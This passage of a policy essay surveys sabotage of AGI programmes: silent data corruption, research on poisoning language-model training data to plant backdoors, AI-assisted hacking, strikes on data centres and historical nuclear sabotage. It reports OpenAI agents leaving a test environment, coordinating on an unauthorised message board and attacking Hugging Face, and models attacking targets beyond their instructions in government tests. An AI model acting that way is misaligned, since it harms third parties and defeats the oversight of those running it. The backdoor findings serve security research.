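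But checkpoints, like other backups, preserve any error that nobody has noticed. Suppose something starts corrupting a model on day 10 of a run and the engineers discover it on day 40. They must go back to day 10 and repeat 30 days of work, assuming they kept a copy that old and can work out when the corruption began.

Chips already cause errors like this by accident. In silent data corruption, a defective chip produces a wrong result without any warning. For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) borrowed 15 machines that a cloud company had withdrawn for this fault. They trained identical models on faulty and healthy machines. During the first stage of training, the loss, the usual measure of a model's errors, was almost the same on both, but the models' weights drifted apart.

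Most of the faulty machines still produced useful models when Ma and colleagues used them for fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a particular task. But one machine had a burst of errors near the end of fine-tuning, and its model scored zero on a reading test. The researchers warn that corruption may affect a run for an unknown period before it shows up in the loss. They cite Google's estimate that silent corruption occurred every week or two during Gemini training.

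One defective machine can affect all the others, because they combine their results to update the model. Wan and colleagues point out that this also makes the source of an error harder to find. The size of an error is a poor guide to the harm it does, because some large errors fade as training continues while other errors keep pushing later updates in the wrong direction (*TrainSDC*, 2026). In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) limited the damage in small models by repeating a training step that looked suspicious, but this works only if the error leaves a visible trace.

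These errors were all accidental, and most did little harm to the finished models. A saboteur would have to choose errors that did serious damage without attracting attention, and there is no public evidence that anyone has done this to a frontier training run. If someone did, the developer might get a slightly disappointing model and never find out why.

### Poisoned data and hidden backdoors

Developers take much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker's ability to plant a backdoor depended much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their percentage of the training data. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage, which for a large model would be an enormous amount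 of text.

Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and their training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The researchers trained each configuration three times. The poisoned documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish when a prompt contained a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

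The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the models with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents contained 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016 per cent. A likely explanation is that larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the dilution.

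Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, however, and the largest model tested was far smaller than a frontier model. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the second stage of training, which turns a raw model into a usable assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out, the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model something as complex as leaking files.

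Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested an attack closer to what a saboteur would want. They poisoned the first stage of training, used only clean data in the second, and produced agents that could operate a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent run a command chosen by the attacker. With 0.1 per cent of the data poisoned, the largest agent, with 4 billion weights, ran the command on 92.7 per cent of test requests containing one kind of trigger and 10.5 per cent of those containing another. These figures overstate the attack's reliability, because they count a request as a success if the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts.

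Without a trigger, the poisoned agents almost never ran the command, and the poisoned 4-billion-weight models scored about the same as a clean one on general tests (58.5 per cent and 58.3 per cent). A developer that relied on such tests would not notice the backdoor. The attack's success rate rose with agent size, from 13.1 per cent in the smallest to 51.9 and then 92.7 per cent in larger ones.

Hu and colleagues used much more poison than the 2025 study did. They trained on 100 billion tokens, so 0.1 per cent is 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as the 250 documents contained. Some of the effect remained in the largest model when they reduced the poison to 0.0005 per cent, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount Souly and colleagues used.

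*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) suggests that poisoning is less reliable than the figure of 250 implies. During fine-tuning, a model learned a backdoor from 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones, but not from 400. With 500 poisoned examples, adding more clean data weakened the effect.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) covers poisoning through comments on public websites, which made models favour one answer over another. After the second stage of training, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the effect and the largest kept less than 15 per cent. This is the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found, possibly because the second stage corrects a preference that appears in ordinary answers but rarely affects a behaviour that needs a trigger. An attacker might have to alter between 100,000 and 1 million web pages to get 250 poisoned documents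 into a training set. An employee or data supplier who could add documents directly would find this much easier.

Developers filter web text before training on it, but the filters score pages mostly on how well they are written. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) includes a test of text from "Poison Fountain", a campaign to spoil AI training data. One standard filter passed 42.6 per cent of this text, compared with 11.2 per cent of real English web pages.

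A false suspicion of a backdoor could also do damage, and a rival might create that suspicion just by spreading a rumour. A government that suspected a backdoor in its best model would have trouble proving that there was none, and might keep the model away from weapons, intelligence work or its own AI research for months.

### AI lowers the cost of breaking in

Many of these operations require breaking into a well-defended network, which has always taken skilled people and a lot of time. AI can now do more of that work. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of task AI could complete with 80 per cent reliability was doubling about every 4.2 months, a sevenfold increase in a year. Length here means how long the task takes skilled people. The estimate comes from a general measure developed by the research group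 METR, but progress on the Institute's own hacking tasks was also ahead of the earlier trend.

The Institute later tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a simulated network. The model completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). If an attacker had the same success rates and each attempt were independent, one success would take, on average, about three or four attempts with the newer model and 16 with the older one.

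The Institute had not asked for these attacks, and their targets were outside the task it had set. The rates therefore partly measure how readily the models went beyond their instructions, and a model ordered to attack might succeed more often. A real network, however, might have alert defenders. The Institute ran the test with OpenAI's protective filters off. Ordinary customers cannot turn these filters off, but a state that had stolen the model's weights could run the model without them.

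The most capable intelligence services already have skilled hackers, so easier intrusion probably helps weaker states and criminal groups more. It also makes attacks harder to attribute, because a sophisticated attack is no longer such good evidence that a major power was responsible.

### A developer's own agents as insiders

OpenAI's own agents became an insider threat in July 2026, while the company was testing their hacking ability in a supposedly isolated environment. Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for much of the AI industry. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked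 mainly to understand how the test was scored.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). If the victim had been a Chinese state laboratory, the Chinese government could have spent those days blaming the US government for an attack that no American official had ordered. OpenAI later paused part of its training for two weeks, a delay that a foreign saboteur might have wanted to cause.

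The agents did not set out to damage OpenAI's work, and nobody has suggested that a rival state planted their behaviour. But Hu and colleagues showed that poisoned data can make a small agent carry out an outsider's commands. If the same were possible with a frontier model, a rival could gain an insider without recruiting anyone. A bribed employee is one person who can work only limited hours and may confess, whereas a developer may run thousands of copies of a backdoored agent, some of which may be writing the software that trains the next model.

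## Physical attacks on data centres and their power supply

A state already at war with its target has little reason to disguise sabotage, and in 2026 Iran, Russia and Ukraine all openly attacked data centres. None of the sites is known to have belonged to an AGI programme, but these attacks are the best available evidence of what a strike could do to such a programme.

### Why the largest sites are exposed

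A large AI data centre is hard to hide and cannot be moved. AI sites tend to be much bigger than ordinary cloud data centres, and their chips make them far more expensive. Each gigawatt of capacity costs at least $50 billion, according to *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* in the Hindustan Times.

Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations says that most of the data centre industry's security standards are about keeping people out (quoted in Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*, a Ukrainian translation of a Scientific American article). Fences and guards do not stop drones, and even an owner who detects one usually needs official permission to jam it or shoot it down.

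An attacker can stop a data centre's chips without reaching them, by cutting off their power or cooling. Generators and cooling equipment often stand outside the main building, and the substation that supplies the power may be kilometres away. Cooling can also take a lot of water. According to the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), the largest sites use up to 19 million litres a day, and much of it comes from small utilities with few computer specialists. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, spent ten months inside the computer network of a Massachusetts utility that supplies both electricity and water. American officials think the group wanted to be able to disrupt essential services during a conflict over Taiwan.

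Physical attacks on the grid have happened in peacetime too. In April 2013 gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose that served Silicon Valley. The repairs took almost a month, and the authorities have never publicly identified the gunmen. The utility avoided a blackout by rerouting power, but rerouting a gigawatt to a single data centre would be much harder.

The length of an outage depends heavily on the availability of spare parts. Harris and Harris write that many critical components have waiting lists of several years. A small explosion could therefore close a site for as long as a large one if both destroyed the same scarce part.

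The United States does not classify data centres as a separate critical infrastructure sector, so no federal agency is responsible for leading the response to an attack on one. The American Security Project considers domestic attackers a more likely threat to American sites than foreign states. Protesters and anti-AI groups have already used home-made explosives against generators and other outdoor equipment. A foreign saboteur could imitate these attacks to avoid blame.

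### The Iranian strikes on Amazon

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A strike near a third AWS site, in Bahrain, damaged it as well. The Uptime Institute, which sets standards for data centres, considers this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

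AWS divides each region into availability zones, each made up of one or more data centres with their own power, cooling and network connections. If one zone fails, the others are meant to take over. The Iranian drone strikes knocked out two of the Emirati region's three zones at once, which was more than the system could handle. Several banks, payment companies and a ride-hailing service reported disruption. AWS said the strikes damaged buildings and cut off power, and that water used to fight the fires caused further damage, according to FOX LA's *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers expose cloud industry’s vulnerability*.

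The Bahrain region lost one zone in March and a second in April, which left the whole region unavailable. Most customers had moved their work elsewhere by then, as AWS had advised. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore access to Bahrain or to one of the Emirati zones, and that it had tried every way of recovering the data customers had left in Bahrain. The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* adds that the next progress report on Bahrain is not due until early 2027. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, describes permanent losses in both countries. In September more than 130 services were still disrupted in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain, and AWS had restored only five in each place.

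Iran's explanations for the strikes differ somewhat. Its Revolutionary Guard said it had targeted the Bahrain site because AWS did work for the American military there. AWS declined to comment. But according to the American Security Project, Iranian state media said the strikes were meant to find out whether the sites hosted military and intelligence work, which would mean that Iran did not already know. Delo's *Podatkovni centri so nova tarča v vojaških spopadih* notes that it is unclear whether Iran was aiming at the Bahrain site at all. Sean Gorman, an American military contractor, said the US government kept its classified work in data centres inside the United States, though the strikes might have affected contractors' data.

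On 21 July, after fighting had resumed, the Revolutionary Guard claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. It called this retaliation for an American strike on the unfinished Darkhovin nuclear power plant. Neither Amazon nor the American or Bahraini government confirmed the attack, and there was no independent evidence of it when TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) appeared. Amazon's Bahrain cloud region had already been offline for months, so the continuing outage did not show whether the attack had happened.

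The March strikes show that dividing a cloud service into zones protects it well against accidents but poorly against an enemy who can hit several zones in one night. They are weaker evidence about the risk to an AGI programme on a state's own territory, because they hit commercial cloud sites within about 320 kilometres of Iran, in a country that was the target of more than 2,800 Iranian drones and missiles during the war. A programme in the middle of the United States would be beyond the range of most such weapons, and a state that fired long-range missiles at it would risk nuclear war.

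### The planned Emirati campus

The strikes have already changed plans for AI in the Gulf. The UAE had intended to build a five-gigawatt AI campus on a single 26-square-kilometre site in Abu Dhabi. At $50 billion a gigawatt, the site would hold at least $250 billion of buildings and equipment. The first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, a data centre that G42 is building for OpenAI.

In April Iran's armed forces released a video in which they named Stargate UAE as a possible target. It included a map of the site's supposed location and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people familiar with the project later confirmed the location, which had not been public and is near an air base that hosts American troops.

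The Emirati authorities now expect to spread most of the campus across the country, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), which relies on anonymous sources. They are considering air defences, underground halls, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data. The first phase will probably stay where it is, with some extra protection. G42 says work is going to plan, but OpenAI still had not signed a lease in September.

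An attacker may slow a programme without attacking it directly, by making investors and tenants nervous. Doug Madory, an internet analyst at the security company Infoblox, compared data centres to ships in the Strait of Hormuz: "if you hit two, you scare the others off." So far companies have been only partly deterred. Amazon and Microsoft still planned to open data centres in Saudi Arabia by the end of 2026, and some companies think defending a site in the Gulf will be cheaper than starting again somewhere else.

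### Strikes on AI computers in Russia

Russia and Ukraine began hitting each other's data centres in the autumn. Russia struck several in Kyiv in September, including one belonging to the hosting company MiroHost on 23 September. MiroHost had reserved capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, and only about one customer in 20 suffered disruption, according to Stokel-Walker. Russian drones hit a data centre in Dnipro on 2 December.

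Ukraine's attacks are more relevant to an AGI programme because some of the targets trained AI models and were far from the front. Between 8 and 11 October, its drones hit three data centres of Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, in Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir. Yandex said the strikes had stopped all work at Sasovo and Vladimir and disabled part of Kaluga (Benson, *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*, 2026). Drones also hit a Sberbank data centre and a server farm of the social network VKontakte. Payments, navigation and cloud services failed persistently, and experts thought repairs could take months or years (Euronews, *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities*, 2026). Sberbank said its services were still running normally.

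Accounts differ on what happened to Yandex's three supercomputers, two of which were at Sasovo. The science news site T-invariant reported that all three had stopped working because the outside air used to cool the data centres had carried soot into the servers. It estimated that cleaning could take up to six months and that replacing the damaged Nvidia chips would take years because of sanctions, according to UA.NEWS's *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026). Yandex later said that the attacks had not damaged the supercomputers and that it was installing them at new sites, according to Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026).

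Yandex has reason to play down the damage, but it knows far more about its machines than outsiders do. Even if its account is accurate, the attacks reduced its computing time, because a supercomputer can't train models while engineers are moving it. A source close to the company said the three machines worked independently, which would make them easier to house in different places.

The strikes also led the Russian state to take more control of computing. Vladimir Putin ordered private data centres to reserve 10 per cent of their capacity and hand it over within 24 hours if the government asks for it, according to TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* (2026). The reserve is for Russian information services, and nothing suggests that the government plans to train AGI with it. But a government that wanted to pool private chips for a national project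 could use an attack to justify a similar order.

### How cheap could an attack be?

Before any of these strikes, Harris and Harris estimated, based on their data-centre tour in November 2024, that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months or more. One special forces operator thought he could destroy a key component for less than $20,000 if he had the right parts. When asked how long the site would take to reopen after such a strike, its head of security answered, "A year? Six months at least."

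Outsiders cannot check this estimate, because the Harrises redacted the component and the method and did not name the site or either man. It concerns a single data centre, and it is unclear whether the price covers anything beyond equipment, such as reconnaissance, getting people into the country, or failed attempts. The Harrises also report that simple, cheap additions to the building would block the least expensive versions of the attack, so some owners may have made these additions since.

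The estimate of six months now looks realistic, because the sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline after that long. The cost of an attack is harder to judge from the Gulf strikes. Analysts usually put the cost of one Iranian Shahed drone at $20,000 to $50,000, close to the Harrises' figure, but Iran launched its drones as part of an enormous bombardment and air defences shot most of them down. A small team inside the target country would need fewer drones. Distance from an enemy's border is not complete protection either, since in June 2025 Ukraine attacked air bases deep inside Russia with small drones that it had smuggled there in lorries.

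### What a programme would lose

The harm to a programme depends on how much of its compute the attacker disables. If a strike closes its only data centre for six months, it loses six months' worth of its total compute. If the same chips were divided equally among five sites, closing one of them for six months would take away a fifth as much, or 1.2 months' worth.

| Event | Compute lost with one site | Compute lost with five equal sites |
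|---|---|---|
| A strike closes one site for six months | 6 months' worth | 1.2 months' worth |
| Strikes close every site for six months | 6 months' worth | 6 months' worth |
| Dispersal makes training 10 per cent less efficient for a year | None | 1.2 months' worth |

Dispersal helps most against an attacker who can manage only one strike, because five sites also give an attacker five targets. If each site had the same 10 per cent chance of being closed for six months, the average loss would be 0.6 months' worth of the programme's compute either way (0.1 × 6 for one site, and 5 × 0.1 × 1.2 for five). The five-site programme would be much less likely to lose everything if the attacks were independent. A programme should not count on that independence, since Iran knocked out two zones on the same day and Ukraine hit three Yandex sites within four days.

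The calculation also assumes that the surviving sites keep working, which they may not if all five are training one model together. The chips in a training run usually have to combine their results after every step, so when a fifth of them go offline, the rest stop. Engineers then have to load the latest checkpoint and divide the work among the remaining chips. If the strike came on day 40 of a 100-day run, the remaining 60 days of work would take 75 days on four sites, and the model would be at least 15 days late. A strike on the links between sites could also halt the run without damaging any chips.

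A programme can recover from an attack only if it has an up-to-date checkpoint stored elsewhere. AWS customers who kept the only copy of their data in Bahrain lost it, while most of MiroHost's customers noticed nothing. But storing more copies of a model's weights also gives spies more opportunities to steal them.

Dispersal also has a permanent drawback, because distance slows the exchange of data between chips. Clubic's *Guerre en Iran* explains that the cables between chips are in effect part of the computer, so a cluster split among several places usually does less useful work for the same money and takes longer to build. This loss need not prevent large training runs, since Google trained the largest of its first Gemini models across several data centres in 2023.

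If dispersal reduces efficiency by 10 per cent, as assumed in the table, the five-site programme would lose as much compute every year as it would from a six-month closure of one site. If an attacker could close only one site a year, dispersal would save compute on average only when the annual chance of such an attack was above 25 per cent. At 25 per cent, the single site would lose an average of 1.5 months' worth of compute a year (0.25 × 6), and the five sites would lose the same amount (1.2 from inefficiency and 0.25 × 1.2 from attacks).

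A programme in a race might split its compute across several sites, accepting a worse average outcome to avoid losing six months at once. It could avoid most of the inefficiency by training a different model at each site, as Yandex could with its independent supercomputers, but then no model would get the whole programme's compute. Alternatively, it could keep one site and harden it. Following Russian guidance on protecting data centres would add 5 to 10 per cent to the cost of each, according to an investor quoted in TechRadar's *Ryssland vill kamouflera sina datacenter för att skydda dem mot bombningar* (2026).

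### When a data centre is a lawful target

The law of armed conflict allows attacks only on combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a building is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage at the time. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but its basic rules bind them as customary law.

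A data centre that processes satellite images for an army can be a military objective even if most of its customers are civilians. The attacker must do everything feasible to verify the target and limit the harm to civilians. The attack is illegal if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage are excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Lawyers disagree about whether lost data or a failed banking service counts as damage.

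Under these rules, the Bahrain site might have been a lawful target if AWS was working for the American military there. Attacking it to find out would not have been lawful, because an attacker has to check first. Russia's defence ministry routinely says that the Ukrainian data centres it hits process intelligence or carry military communications, as CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026) reports. If true, those claims would help meet the first condition, but no independent source has confirmed them. Ukraine called its strikes on Yandex retaliation for Russian attacks on similar targets. Retaliation alone does not make a strike lawful, because the protocol, which binds both countries, forbids reprisals against civilian property.

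An AGI laboratory could be a military objective if it supplied models that an army was using in a war. If it only might produce something useful to the army one day, its status would depend on how firm the plans for military use were. The United States defines military objectives more broadly than most countries and includes some economic targets that sustain an enemy's war effort, which could cover more of the AI industry.

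In peacetime the United Nations Charter prohibits the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Training a model is not an armed attack, so bombing a rival's laboratory to stop it from building AGI would almost certainly be illegal, as would threatening to do so. Illegality might not prevent such an attack. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, but Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007.

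## What sabotage and spying did to nuclear weapons programmes

There is no public evidence that any government has sabotaged a rival's AGI programme. The best historical evidence comes from nuclear weapons programmes, which rivals have spied on and bombed since the 1940s and, more recently, infected with malware.

| Case | What the attacker knew | What it took or damaged | Length of the delay | How the target responded |
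|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, 1940s | A great deal, from scientists inside | Took bomb designs | None; the spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years | Built a more powerful bomb |
| Vemork, Norway, 1943–44 | The plant very well, Germany's plans poorly | Heavy water and the equipment that made it | Months of production | Repaired the plant, then gave it up |
| American plans against China, 1961–64 | Some of the sites, but not the type of bomb | Nothing, because the United States did not attack | None; planners expected four or five years from an attack | Tested a bomb |
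| Osirak, Iraq, 1981 | The reactor well, Iraq's intentions less well | The reactor | Disputed | Began a larger, secret programme |
| Stuxnet, Iran, about 2009–10 | The plant's control equipment in detail | Probably about 1,000 centrifuges | Disputed; from almost nothing to two years | Replaced the machines and expanded |
| Strikes on Iran, 2025–26 | The main sites well, the uranium poorly | Enrichment plants | About six months, on American estimates | Shut inspectors out of the bombed sites |

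### Soviet spies at Los Alamos

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, was the most valuable Soviet source inside the Manhattan Project. In June 1945, weeks before the first nuclear test, he handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Another physicist there, Theodore Hall, independently passed on information about the same design, so the Soviets could compare the two accounts. The bomb they tested on 29 August 1949 was a close copy of the American design.

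In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimates that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. The stolen designs could not save more time because the Soviets still had to find uranium, build a reactor and extract plutonium, which took most of the four years between Fuchs's description of the bomb and the Soviet test. Soviet physicists thought they had saved about another year by seizing some 100 tonnes of uranium compounds in Germany in 1945. Obtaining this scarce material may therefore have saved almost as much time as the spying did.

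The United States did not know how far the Soviets had got. In mid-1949 the CIA thought 1953 was the most likely year for a first Soviet bomb, and American officials learned of the first Soviet test only when an aircraft collected radioactive dust from it. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, too late to undo the damage. President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb that month, mainly because of the Soviet test.

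### Heavy water at Vemork

German scientists wanted heavy water, a rare form of water that allows a reactor to run on natural uranium. Almost all of their supply came from a plant at Vemork in occupied Norway. The British knew the plant well because Leif Tronstad, a chemist who had helped to design its heavy-water equipment, had escaped to Britain. Even so, their first raid failed in November 1942 when two gliders carrying British troops crashed. The Germans executed the survivors.

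In February 1943 a small Norwegian team got into the building, blew up the cells that produced the heavy water and escaped. The explosion destroyed about 500 kilograms of heavy water, but the Germans had the plant working again within months. American bombers attacked in November, killing about 20 Norwegian civilians. The bombs did little damage to the cells in the basement, but the Germans decided to stop production and move the remaining heavy water to Germany. Norwegian saboteurs then sank the ferry carrying it, killing 18 people.

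Cutting off one material therefore took a year and three successful operations. Germany was not close to building the bomb that the Allies feared, because its officials had decided in 1942 not to attempt one on an industrial scale. The Allies learned this only in late 1944, when an American team found German physicists' papers in Strasbourg. The sabotage may have kept Germany from getting an experimental reactor to work, but it probably did not prevent a bomb.

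### The attack on China that never happened

President Kennedy sometimes thought aloud about sending an "anonymous airplane" to destroy China's nuclear facilities. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to show that his administration also discussed raids with Taiwan, asked the Soviet Union for help and drew up plans for air strikes.

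They did so with poor information. American analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, as other countries' had, and believed that the reactor was at Baotou. In fact, Baotou was a fuel plant, and China was building its plutonium reactor at Jiuquan. The first bomb used uranium enriched at Lanzhou. The Americans knew about the Lanzhou plant but thought it was behind schedule, although it had produced uranium suitable for a bomb by January 1964. A raid on Baotou would have missed the reactor, though it might by luck have hampered enrichment, because the plant made a material used in the process.

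Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, studied options for attacking China's nuclear sites in 1964. He thought an American air attack would need too many flights, while a team of 100 Taiwanese saboteurs could badly damage a site but not destroy it. Even a successful attack would delay China by "perhaps four or five years", after which it would probably have rebuilt its plants underground with better air defences. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. The one large benefit Johnson saw was that India and Japan would have less reason to build their own bombs. But he expected a nuclear China to remain cautious, and thought the threat too small to justify the risks of an attack.

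On 15 September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked American attack on China's nuclear facilities, and he agreed. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador showed no interest in joint action. On 15 October CIA scientists wrote that a Chinese test could come at any time and would probably take place within six to eight months. China tested its bomb the next day. The Americans did not know that the bomb contained uranium until they analysed the debris.

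Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would undoubtedly have done far more harm than good. "Undoubtedly" is too strong for a claim about an attack that did not happen. The fear about India was also reasonable, since India tested a nuclear device in 1974. But the Americans would have attacked a programme they did not understand, to prevent Chinese aggression that did not follow.

### Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that Israel feared would produce plutonium for bombs. It is unclear whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb.

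Thirty years later, Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* to argue that the raid had set off a secret weapons programme where none had existed. The raid also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. The programme was very inefficient, but after a decade Iraq was almost able to build a bomb. Saddam Hussein committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money after the raid, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*. International inspectors who entered Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War were surprised by how much they found.

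Defenders of the raid argue that it kept Iraq from having a nuclear weapon when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the Gulf War, later thanked the Israeli general who had commanded the air force in 1981 for making the war easier. This argument holds only if Iraq could have used Osirak to make a bomb. The reactor was poorly suited to producing plutonium, and Iraq would have had to hide the work from French technicians and international inspectors. If either had discovered it, France would probably have stopped supplying fuel.

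Saddam might eventually have started a weapons programme even without the raid, so nobody can say exactly how much time Israel gained or lost. But Braut-Hegghammer's account explains more of what happened next, including the larger budget and the switch to uranium enrichment. Iraq's defeat in 1991 and the inspections that followed ended the programme, and the Israelis could not have counted on either in 1981.

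### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malware that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, although neither has officially admitted it. It changed the speed of the centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz and disabled the warnings that would have alerted their operators. Its creators seem to have known details of the plant's control equipment that even international inspectors did not know.

The usual estimate of the damage comes from *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010). Inspectors' reports showed that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, out of a peak of 8,692. Albright and his colleagues thought Stuxnet was a reasonable explanation but could not rule out badly made parts. Up to 10 per cent of these machines broke in an ordinary year, or about 870 at the plant's peak, so Stuxnet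 may have added roughly a year's normal breakage within a few months.

Production of enriched uranium nevertheless rose during the same period and stayed higher, though the plant still produced much less than its designers had intended. American officials told The New York Times in 2012 that the operation had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. The researcher Ivanka Barzashka argued in 2013 that the evidence of damage was inconclusive and that the attack might even have helped Iran, partly by making it more careful. The production figures make a two-year delay hard to believe, unless Iran would otherwise have expanded much faster. Officials who had approved the operation also had an incentive to believe that it worked.

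The political scientist Lindsay argues in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) that such a complex weapon mainly gives powerful states a small additional advantage, and that they find it most attractive when the risk of retaliation deters them from open force. Some people had seen Stuxnet as proof that weak states could now cripple strong ones cheaply. Albright and his colleagues worried about imitation, because Stuxnet had spread far beyond its target and other states might feel entitled to use a similar weapon against American infrastructure.

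### The strikes on Iran

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States attacked Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan on 22 June. Before the war, American intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a bomb within three to six months if it decided to. Their estimate after the war was six months longer, at nine to twelve months, according to JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* (2026), which cites anonymous sources who spoke to Reuters.

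A second bombing campaign began on 28 February 2026. It concentrated on conventional military targets, though Israel also hit several nuclear sites. The Express Tribune's *War fails to cripple Iran's nuclear capability* (2026) reports that the American estimate had not changed after two months. The White House maintained that the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" the facilities. Both claims could be partly true, because Iran could have lost its enrichment plants but kept the uranium it had already enriched.

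Before the war Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, most of the way to the level used in bombs. In August 2026 experts thought it might still have enough for up to ten weapons after further processing, according to Ynetnews' *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). The American estimates also cover only the time Iran would need to build a bomb once it started. If Iran has not decided to build one, the strikes have delayed a project it had not started, and could give it a reason to start.

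The bombing also reduced what outsiders knew about the programme. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began first. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026). Iran had not let inspectors back into any of the sites bombed in 2025.

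American analysts concluded in July that the strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). By September attention had turned to Pickaxe Mountain, a nuclear site deep underground that Trump had repeatedly threatened to attack, Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) reports.

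### Why delay is more common than defeat

Attackers usually destroyed equipment, while the target kept its scientists and its reasons for wanting a bomb. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief from the journal International Security, warns that strikes may halt a programme only temporarily, push it into secrecy and give the attacker a false sense of security. Iraq moved to secret enrichment after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor, and Robert Johnson expected China to do something similar if it was attacked.

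Syria is the main exception. Israel destroyed a reactor there in 2007, and there is no public evidence that Syria rebuilt it. But bombing seems to work best against a country that cannot replace what it has lost, and Syria had depended on North Korean help and fell into civil war four years later.

A delay can be valuable if the attacker uses the time or if something else stops the programme, as the Gulf War did in Iraq. There are too few cases to calculate a success rate. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* surveys attacks that governments carried out or considered, and finds that those carried out were relatively rare. The public record may understate covert sabotage, because the most successful operations could be ones that nobody has noticed.

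Attackers tended to know much more about individual buildings than about the programmes they belonged to. The Norwegian saboteurs knew their way around Vemork, and Stuxnet's creators knew the control equipment at Natanz. But the Allies overestimated the German programme, the CIA underestimated the Soviet one, and American analysts were wrong about China's bomb until after it exploded. An attacker can therefore know enough to destroy a building without knowing whether destroying it will prevent a bomb.

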